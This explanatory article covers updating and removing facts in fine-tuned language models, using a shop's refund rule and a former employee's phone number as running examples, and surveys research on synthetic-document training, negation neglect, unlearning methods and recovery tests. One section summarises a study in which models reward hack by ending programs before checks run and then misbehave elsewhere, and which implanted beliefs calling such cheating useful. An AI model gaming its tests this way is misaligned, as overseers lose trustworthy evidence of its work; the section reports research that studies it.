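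Generating a set of 40,000 documents with an inexpensive Claude model cost about $80. At that rate, 10,000 documents for the refund rule would cost $20, and 10,000 for each of 100 changed rules would cost $2,000, not including training. But most of the experiments implanted one claim per model, so there is much less evidence about changing 100 rules together.

The documents were all in English, but the models gave the new answer as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Across models from 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones adopted the claims at least as well as smaller ones.

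Models trained only on the synthetic documents also tended to bring up the claim where it did not belong. For example, the company's chatbot might mention the 14-day period to someone asking about opening hours. The web pages in step 4 and the marker in step 3 greatly reduced this but did not eliminate it. The marker works because the model learns to raise the subject when the marker is present, and customers never type it.

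### Passing the tests without losing the old association

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a reason to doubt even good results on these tests. It studies reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's checks without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the checks run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to behave badly in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being a bad assistant. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this.

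Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then expressed that view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently. The replacement had worked by the measures Slocum and colleagues devised.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Its behaviour elsewhere became worse than that of models trained without the documents. On a combined score for misconduct, training runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. In a separate experiment, they used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views. The model did not already have this link, and the documents shaped its later behaviour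 as intended. They conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one, at least at the scale they tried.

An attitude to cheating is very different from a refund period, and the old association here is probably much stronger than a preference for 30 days. But the order of training could still matter to the company. If it replaces the rule and later trains the model on two years of customer service conversations, many of them will show staff approving returns on day 25. Nobody has tested that case, but the company should test the refund questions again after any such training.

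### Telling the model that the old rule is wrong

The company might also try to deny the old rule explicitly by training the model on last year's handbook, with "superseded" stamped on every page, followed by the new one. But the model may learn the old rule despite the stamp.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document warning that the content was false. The notice made the model less likely to adopt the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the others, even when it listed what was false. When asked about such a document, the model readily identified it as untrustworthy, but it didn't apply that judgement during training.

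In 2026 researchers tested much heavier warnings and named the effect negation neglect. They invented six claims, one being that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded documents about each with several sentences insisting that the story was fabricated. They then trained Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on the results:

| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
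|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The effect persisted when a warning came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Adding the true version, naming the actual winner, reduced the figure to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence worked best, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres". For the two claims tested that way, the rates were 0% and 7%.

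The training objective partly explains this. A model trained to predict the words of a false story gets better at producing that story, and a warning three sentences earlier changes few of those predictions. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also got the model to deny a claim while predicting the documents just as well. They did this by adding 150 questions about the claim, with answers that rejected or ignored it. When they removed those questions and continued training, the model went back to treating the claim as true, so ordinary training moved the model away from a solution that respected the warnings.

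These claims were false and new to the model, whereas the 30-day rule used to be true and the model has already learned it. The company shouldn't assume that stamped pages are harmless in the second case. It should leave the old handbook out of the training data and write "customers have 14 days" wherever it can. Where a document has to mention the old figure, the denial should be in the same clause, as in "customers no longer have 30 days". Even this wording does a little harm. The 7% came from a claim about an invented man who was not a dentist. When asked openly, the trained model denied that he was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

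### Real and invented things

Training a model on confident documents about things that never happened may also affect what else it accepts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. Then they asked about 24 real things, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 invented ones of the same kinds, such as a mineral called orrenite. Each question ended partway through the answer ("It is"), and they compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word:

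$$p = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

The separation is the average $p$ for real things minus the average $p$ for invented ones. It is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that can't.

| | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After training on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

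The models remained confident about real things, and the whole loss came from accepting invented ones. The score for well-known fiction fell far less, from 0.992 to 0.925, so the models still identified Hogwarts as fictional. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the loss.

For example, a shop's chatbot could confirm the terms of a nonexistent "Platinum Returns Plan" because a customer asked about it. The company can check for this using the questions already in its test set about rules that appear in no edition.

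It is unclear how much of this damage a truthful update would do. The documents in this experiment invented researchers, institutions and evidence to support false claims, which documents about the refund rule would not need to do. Sutradhar and Roger also describe training these models on the synthetic documents alone, and adding an equal share of web pages might help. They did test a different remedy, which trains one model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each fact stated in the prompt. Its separation was 0.842, but the company would still have to put the refund rule in the prompt.

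### When the company can rely on a replacement

The company may not need to replace the old fact. If it still has a version of the model from before the training on last year's handbook, or can remove the adapter that holds that training, it should go back to that version and train only on the new edition. The task is then much closer to adding a fact. The model will still tend to answer 30 days because of what it learned about shops in general, but it will not have learned that this shop gives 30 days.

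If it can't go back, the evidence favours training on synthetic documents over editing the model directly. Editing may be adequate for a few isolated facts, such as a department head's name, if the model's design is known to work with it. A refund period has too many consequences for editing to be adequate.

The documents should cover as many situations as the rule does. They might include returns pages, replies to customers on day 10 and day 20, staff training exercises, and worked date calculations, all consistent with 14 days. If the company also uses self-distillation, it should apply the penalty only to ordinary text, not to the refund documents. Slocum and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model. The model became less likely to bring up the new claim where it didn't belong, and it retained the claim almost as well. However, the penalty had to be very large, and the marker still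 worked better.

On current evidence, replacing a fact this way reliably changes the model's usual answer when the new fact is plausible and the old one is fairly weakly established in the model, but it doesn't reliably eliminate the old answer. A good test can only set an upper limit on how often the old answer returns. If none of the answers to 300 varied questions uses the old 30-day refund rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). A chatbot that handles 10,000 refund questions a month might then give the old rule to 100 customers, assuming the test questions resemble what customers ask.

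Whether 100 is too many depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Fine-tuning alone is good enough for the name of the staff canteen, but probably not for a refund period, which the company may have to honour once its chatbot has promised it.

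## Removing facts by further training

Removing the former employee's home address and phone number is a different problem from updating the refund rule, because the company has no new fact to put in their place. It wants the model to stop giving out the details and, if possible, to stop containing them. Researchers use "unlearning" for almost any change to a trained model that has this purpose. Whether a change is good enough depends on who is asking for it and what they are entitled to.

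### Who asks for removal, and what would satisfy them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, to have their data erased. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint under these rules because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block prompts containing his name, which would also block all other information about him. Austria's regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025.

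A second complaint concerned a more serious error than a wrong date. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself and got a false story that he had murdered two of his children, along with the correct home town and number of children. noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, but also argued that nobody could be sure the output was gone unless OpenAI retrained the model entirely. Ireland's regulator now has this complaint as well. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* points out that such a story is new text, not a copy of an error in the training data, and asks whether every statement of this kind counts as personal data. If no training document contained the story, OpenAI cannot remove it by deleting a document from the training data.

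The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep national regulators consistent, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model may itself contain personal data, because training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even though the model holds no separate records. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, after weighing the harm against the cost and feasibility. The opinion mentions training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but only as an extra safeguard. It doesn't settle whether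 suppression, which makes a fact harder to bring out but leaves it in the weights, would satisfy a request for erasure.

Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can now ask the company to keep particular details out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI weighs their privacy against the public interest. It promises to change the answers but does not mention changing the weights.

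Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, as PPC Land reported. The alleged violations included problems with the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, as well as an unreported data breach (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Even a ruling on the merits would probably not have determined what counts as erasure from a model.

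Copyright owners can ask a developer to remove what a model learned from their work, as well as to stop the model from reproducing it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a developer who trains a model on a mathematical reasoning dataset without the right to use it. If the developer makes the model fail the questions in that dataset, the model may still have the general skill it learned from them. A publisher might object to what a model learned from its books even if the model never quotes them.

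People who want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, have the opposite priority. They want the knowledge gone regardless of which documents taught it to the model, and someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. Yoon and colleagues ask whether removing knowledge of bomb-making should mean removing only the step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry too.

### Two different aims

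One possible aim is a model equal to one that never trained on certain data. The data whose influence must go is the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. Because training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, retraining on the retain set could produce many slightly different models. The formal standard compares probabilities over all of them:

$$\Pr[U \in Z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in Z] + \delta$$

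Here $D$ is all the training data, $F$ is the forget set, $A(D \setminus F)$ is a model trained without it, $U$ is the model after unlearning, and $Z$ is any collection of possible models. The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning is exactly equivalent to retraining. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than the other.

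The other aim is to stop a model from showing certain knowledge, wherever it came from. Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers confuse these aims, but the papers use "unlearning" in conflicting ways. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls the first aim "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for the first aim and call work on the second suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. A company buying an "unlearned" model should ask which aim the seller means.

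Triantafillou and colleagues also set a higher standard for the second aim than stopping the model from producing the concept. They compare against a model trained without any examples of the concept, including those missing from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues found that the most common test in practice only checks whether the model still produces the reference answer.

How far apart the two aims are depends on the fact. One measure is the memorization score, which Triantafillou and colleagues use to explain the distinction:

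$$\text{mem} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with the example}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it})$$

Suppose the model gives the refund period correctly 95% of the time after training on a certain page and 90% of the time without that page, because five other pages also state it. The score is 0.05, and even if the page's influence were deleted perfectly, the model would still be right 90% of the time. For a phone number that appears on only one page, the figures might be 90% and zero. The model can't work out the number from anything else, so removing the page's influence also removes the knowledge. The same is true whenever the forget set contains every example of a fact, which is achievable for a phone number if the company can find all the copies.

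The first aim also rules out removing too much. A model retrained without the phone number could still name the head of the accounts department, and might give a made-up number if asked for one. A model that refuses every question about staff is a poor match for the retrained model, although it would pass a test that only checked for the phone number.

### Training a model to forget

Most methods for making a model forget fine-tune it with an altered loss. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the general pattern as a forgetting loss plus a retaining loss, sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

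Gradient ascent uses only the forgetting part. It takes the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_F$, and reverses its sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\mathcal{L}_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. Ordinary training makes the phone number more probable after the employee's name, and gradient ascent makes it less probable.

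This loss has no minimum. When a token's probability falls from one half to one in a hundred, the loss falls from −0.69 to −4.6, and at one in a million it reaches −13.8. By then the model will practically never produce the number, but training can still lower the loss. The push on the token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor grows from 0.5 to 0.99 as $p$ falls from one half to one in a hundred, whereas in ordinary training it shrinks as the model learns.

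Gradient ascent's growing updates change weights that also serve other purposes, and the forget set contains many ordinary words. If the forget set includes the sentence "Call after six on this number", gradient ascent also trains the model against predicting "call" and "after". *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) explains that training that goes too far can erase related abilities and often leaves a model that writes gibberish.

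Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on a retain set, $\mathcal{L}_R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}_F + a\,\mathcal{L}_R$$

The number $a$ sets how much the retained text counts. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes some versions that replace $\mathcal{L}_R$ with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retained text. This is similar to the self-distillation that protects old facts when a model learns new ones.

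The retain set protects only what resembles it, and the combined loss still has no minimum. With $a = 1$, raising the forget loss from 5 to 15 lowers the combined loss by 10, which more than offsets a rise in the retain loss from 2 to 6. The two parts can also push the same weights in opposite directions. One remedy that Ren and colleagues describe scales both gradients to the same length before combining them, so that the forgetting gradient can't overwhelm the other by being larger.

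Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting loss itself so that it levels off. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

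$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable, so training nearly stops lowering its probability. A smaller $\beta$ delays this.

Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO drives a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. NPO still starts by changing the same shared weights in the same way, so developers commonly add a retaining loss here too. Another weakness, according to Spracklen and colleagues, is that the frozen copy becomes an increasingly outdated reference during a long training run.

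Representation misdirection works on the model's internal vectors instead of its output probabilities. Training pushes the vectors for the forget set at one chosen layer towards a random direction, while holding the vectors for the retain set where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 + a\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

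RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. In its loss, $h_\theta$ is the activation vector of the model being trained at that layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. After training, when a prompt resembles the forget set, the later layers receive a vector they can't use. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss can't fall below zero.

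Researchers use the method mainly for dangerous knowledge, where the topic is broad and an incoherent answer is acceptable. It is too imprecise for removing the employee's address. If the prompt "Who designed the returns form?" produces vectors close to those for the employee's page, the model may lose the answer to that harmless question as well as the address. Ren and colleagues class the method as suppression because it is meant to control what the model does, not remove what it learned.

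### Training on substitute answers

The company could avoid these unusual losses by training the model to say something else. The best-known example is the 2023 study by Eldan and Russinovich, who tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. Their difficulty was that a novel has no correct replacement text, so they had to produce one:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it predicts their contents more strongly than the original does.
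2. Compare the two models' scores for each possible next token. A token whose score rises in the copy is probably specific to the books.
3. Lower the scores of those tokens and take the new favourite as the generic prediction. Also replace distinctive names in the text with ordinary ones.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the books, with the generic predictions as the answers.

The calculation in the third step is

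$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

where each $v$ is a token's score. Suppose the prompt asks for the name of Harry's best friend. The original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "Tom" at 6, and the further-trained copy scores them at 11 and 6. With $\alpha = 1$, "Ron" drops to 8 − 3 = 5 and "Tom" stays at 6, so the training answer becomes "Tom".

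Because this is ordinary fine-tuning towards a definite answer, it doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does. However, it teaches the model to make things up. That hardly matters when the text to be forgotten is a novel, but when it is the employee's phone number, the generic prediction would be another plausible number, which could belong to a stranger.

Many researchers train models to answer "I don't know", which is a safer substitute. However, these refusals spread to similar questions. A model that learns to refuse questions about one former employee may also refuse to give the current payroll office's number. The training data should therefore include similar questions with their real answers.

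### When suppression is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether anything remains in the weights. Spracklen and colleagues wanted to stop models from recommending software packages that don't exist, because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Their system repeatedly samples code from the model, checks the package names against the real registry, and trains on the result. It treats three kinds of token differently:

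- ordinary training reinforces real package names;
- NPO suppresses invented ones;
- a weaker version of the ordinary loss keeps everything else close to what the model already wrote.

The system then rewrites the prompts to look for new ways to trigger invented package names, and repeats the cycle. This reduced invented packages by 88% on prompts not used in training, with little or no drop in scores on standard coding tests.

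This is easier than most removal tasks, because a registry shows whether each name is real and nobody needs the invented ones. Two parts of the design would still suit the phone number. The company can apply the forgetting loss only to the digits, and it can keep searching for new prompts that make the model output the number.

### Retraining, replay and filtering

The most reliable way to make a model equivalent to one that never trained on certain data is to retrain it without that data. For a leading model, that means repeating training on tens of trillions of tokens, and a new removal request could require doing so again the next day. Yoon and colleagues note that exact equivalence is rarely attainable for large models.

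Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, shows that a developer who prepares for deletion can achieve an exact result by replaying part of the training:

1. During the original run, record which examples went into each small batch, the random seed and the learning rate, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. When a request arrives, delete the examples from the stored data and find the latest checkpoint from before the model first met any of them.
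3. Repeat the training from that checkpoint. Put a dummy example that contributes nothing to the loss wherever a deleted one used to be, so that everything else happens in the same order.

After a random 5% of the examples were deleted, a replayed model with 2.8 billion weights was bit-for-bit identical to one from a separate run of the same procedure. The method also worked on a Llama model with about a billion weights when 400 of 4,000 examples about fictitious authors were deleted.

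The guarantee covers only experiments on a single GPU with fixed software, and developers generally can't apply it to a model whose original training run they did not record. It also covers only a match with a retraining in which dummies replace the deleted examples. When the experiment instead let the remaining examples fill the gaps, as an ordinary retraining would, the weights were different.

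Replay can also take a lot of compute. If a run makes one pass through the data and the deleted examples fall at random points, then on average deleting one example requires replaying half of the run, deleting nine requires replaying 90%, and deleting $k$ requires replaying $k/(k+1)$. If the run makes ten passes, every example appears in the first one, so deleting even one example requires replaying at least nine-tenths of the run.

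To reduce this cost, some developers train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion request affects only one part. A company could similarly keep personal details in a separate LoRA adapter. Deleting that adapter, along with its backups and any merged copies, would remove the details completely.

Filtering before training avoids the problem. The EDPB suggests measures such as replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving out intrusive websites, keeping an opt-out list, and waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object.

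The main drawback of filtering the training data is that the developer has to know in advance what to look for and search all of the data for it. A filter for phone numbers can miss one written out in words, and may also delete the numbers of shops and hospitals. Filtering for dangerous knowledge is harder because the developer has to judge where chemistry ends and bomb-making begins, and a strict filter could leave the model worse at ordinary science. Filtering also can't remove facts from a model that has already been trained.

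### The former employee's details

The company is in a much better position than OpenAI because it added the details itself by fine-tuning. If it has kept the version of the model from before it trained on last year's handbook, it can retrain without the data by repeating only the handbook stage. Even with 80 million tokens of generated text, that stage is a tiny fraction of the size of pre-training. The same run can also deal with the refund rule.

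The forget set is larger than one page, however. If the company used a language model to rewrite last year's handbook into thousands of training texts, many of them may contain the address or the number. Questions and answers generated from the page may also contain these details, as may chat logs that include them in the old model's replies. The company must keep all of these out of the new run. It should also remove the home contact details of current staff, which a customer chatbot does not need.

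The company should then ask the older version for the number. If that version can already produce it, perhaps because the number was in a public directory, the details came from the developer's pre-training data and the company can't remove them by retraining. It also can't remove them this way if it no longer has the older version.

In either case, suppression in two layers is probably the most practical choice. The company can fine-tune with NPO on the digits and the address, in many wordings, including reversed questions. The retain set should contain other people's office numbers, harmless facts about the employee that the model should keep, and ordinary text.

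The second layer is a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it. This should work better than OpenAI's filter could for Schrems, because the company can block a home phone number wherever it appears, whereas many people share a date of birth. The filter should also catch the number when it is spaced differently or written in words. It cannot stop someone who has a copy of the weights from getting the number, so the company should not release the weights.

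The company also needs to decide when to stop the fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the number would give it about the same probability as any other number with the same area code. The company can measure the average probability that the model gives to a few hundred invented numbers, and stop when the real one falls to that level. If training pushes it much lower, someone who can read the model's probabilities could identify the real number again by its unusually low probability.

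## Testing whether a removed fact is gone

After trying to remove the former employee's home phone number, the company asks the model for it, and the model answers "I don't know". The company would see the same answer whether the number was gone from the weights, the model had learned to refuse all such questions, or it had learned to refuse them only in the wordings used in training.

The last case is common. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares models after unlearning with models that never learned the facts. Many of the unlearned models matched the never-trained ones on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases, the unlearned models' loss on the removed facts was on average 2.82 lower, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on the unwanted text did worst, with 77 to 87% of the models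 they produced failing the check on new paraphrases. Only 3 of 820 models met all of the paper's criteria, although the paper attributes this more to its strict thresholds than to the methods.

Testing more wordings helps, but the company can't test them all, so a better definition of removal would not depend on which questions someone asks.

### A criterion based on the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give such a definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine another world in which it was founded in 1949 and every document gave that year. A developer trains a model in each world and then removes the fact from both. If the removal is complete, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

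$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $\theta$ is the trained model's weights and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty. If someone with the weights could name the right year 90% of the time, the weights would carry at least 0.53 bits about it.

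A model that has learned to avoid "1948" fails this criterion, because in the other world it would avoid "1949". The criterion applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as a phone number, so it probably doesn't apply to a refund period.

Nobody can calculate $I$ for a commercial model, because that would require training many copies in both worlds. Deeb and Roger therefore use a test that approximates $I$.

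### Retraining on some of the removed facts

If unlearning only teaches a model to hide facts, training it to give some of them again may also bring back the others. If the facts are gone, relearning some of them shouldn't help with the rest. The test has four steps:

1. Collect 785 facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
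3. Retrain the model on 628 of them.
4. Ask about the other 157.

Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If it gets the second date right after retraining on the first, it probably still had that date in its weights. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

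Both accuracies are for the 157 facts left out of retraining. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

They also checked the test on facts they knew the model still held. They taught a model the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then hid those years by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the people's birth years brought it back to 83% for the others. If the original model would also have scored 98% after retraining, the recovery rate is 0.83 / 0.98, or about 85%. The questions had four options, so a model that guessed would score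 25%, for a recovery rate of about 26%, which makes zero an unrealistic target.

In the one case where two methods did well, Deeb and Roger planted the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then removed them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods came close to passing.

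Deeb and Roger warn that this result is probably too optimistic for other facts, because fine-tuning may make superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The result also comes from a single dataset. In an earlier version of that dataset, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the facts. Many other studies also test unlearning on invented facts planted by fine-tuning, so their good results may not apply to facts learned in pre-training. The company also added the phone number by fine-tuning, but if it trained on thousands of texts generated from the old handbook, the number may be harder to remove than the birthdays were.

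A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but a low rate is weaker evidence that they are gone. Each fact could be hidden in a different way, so that restoring some would not restore the others. The test also needs many independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as coding.

### Whether the forgetting lasts

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied a wider range of retraining. They trained unlearned models briefly on the removed texts themselves, on texts the model was supposed to keep, or on unrelated texts. They then classified each result by whether the removed knowledge came back and whether the unlearning had damaged other knowledge. These are some of their results for Yi-6B, an open model, with scientific abstracts and computer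 code as the texts. Each cell gives accuracy before unlearning, after it, and after retraining:

| Unlearning method | Retrained on | Removed texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests | Removed texts | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| The same, with a learning rate six times as high | Removed texts | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests | Other texts | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |
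| The same, with twice the learning rate | Unrelated texts | 78.9% → 27.8% → 31.5% | 65.5% → 51.4% → 53.5% |

In the first row, the recovery on the removed texts is weak evidence by itself, because the retraining could have taught them again. The last column is more convincing because accuracy on the other texts returned almost to its original level, even though the retraining did not include them. Most of that model's knowledge was still there although it had seemed ruined, whereas the model in the second row really was ruined.

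The last two rows are the closest that Xu and colleagues came to permanent removal without severely damaging the model, though it still lost 10 to 14 points on the other texts. WAGLE limits the changes to the weights that matter most for the removed texts. Xu and colleagues are right to call the result only "seemingly irreversible", because the model could still predict a good deal of the removed texts. They also did not retrain it on any of those texts, although in their main experiments a tenth of them was enough to restore performance.

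Xu and colleagues hoped to predict recovery without retraining, by measuring how far unlearning had moved the model's internal vectors. For gradient ascent with the same retraining data, larger movements predicted poorer recovery. Outside those conditions, the distance is of little use. The models in the first and third rows had moved similar distances, 11.5 and 11.8 units, but only the first recovered completely. They conclude that no single measure can certify deletion.

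*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes another internal measure, which checks whether words linked to a removed subject are still close to the model's output. It predicted how quickly a model would recover the removed knowledge, but not which facts would return, so a company couldn't use it to tell whether a particular phone number would come back.

### Why unrelated training can bring facts back

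Removed facts can return even when nobody is trying to recover them. A company might remove a phone number, fine-tune the model on harmless customer conversations a month later, and find that the model produces the number again. Earlier research suggested that this happens mainly when the new training data covers a related topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar sentence structure matters more than a related topic.

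They first repeated the earlier comparison with equal amounts of training, and the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In a test with facts about Harry Potter, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much of the removed knowledge as passages about the character did.

They then used a dataset about invented authors and removed everything about ten of them from a Llama 2 model. They tested whether further training would make the model give an author's full name again when asked who was born in a certain city on a certain date. They trained some models on other facts about the same authors, and others on the full names of different authors, using questions worded like the original ones. Training on the similarly worded questions brought back more of the removed names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent,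 it quickly brought names back, while training on other facts about the same authors brought back none.

The removed facts seem to have returned because unlearning mostly suppressed the wrong words. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" contains a stock phrase and a name. The phrase appeared in so many of the removed answers that unlearning reduced its probability more than that of the names. Later training on similar answers restored the phrase, and the model then completed it with the name.

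This suggests rewriting the questions in many forms before unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this and ran 50 steps of gradient ascent, none of the names returned during retraining on the similarly worded questions. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, perhaps because it needed fewer steps to forget. However, the facts were again invented and planted by fine-tuning. Sentence structure also probably doesn't fully explain why removed facts return, since Deeb and Roger removed facts as plain sentences and recovered them by training on multiple-choice questions.

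For the company, the risk would come from later training on questions such as "What is the phone number of the returns desk?" A filter for the former employee's name would not catch such questions.

### Moving vectors between models

Researchers can examine what a model's layers still contain instead of retraining it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one trained without the removed facts. Activation patching means replacing a model's internal vectors at one layer with those from another model, then running the remaining layers as usual.

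1. Give the original model a question and its answer, and record the probability of the answer.
2. Replace its vectors at one layer with the clean model's. If the answer becomes less probable, the original vectors held something that the clean ones lack. Call the drop in log-probability $\Delta^{\text{clean}}$.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's vectors to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$.
4. Divide the second drop by the first, and repeat for every layer where the first drop is more than 0.05.

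The score is an average of these ratios, with more weight for layers that hold more of the fact:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{clean}}\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{clean}}}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{clean}}} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1}$$

The unlearning depth score (UDS) is 1 when the unlearned model's vectors are no more useful for producing the answer than the clean model's, and 0 when the fact is intact. In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the model had learned to say "I don't know". At layer 13, the clean model's vectors lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.299 and the unlearned model's vectors lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. Across all layers the score was 0.209, so most of the fact was still there. A simpler method, which converts each layer's vectors directly into words, gave 0.801. Lee and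 colleagues explain that unlearning had changed how the vectors represented the fact, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

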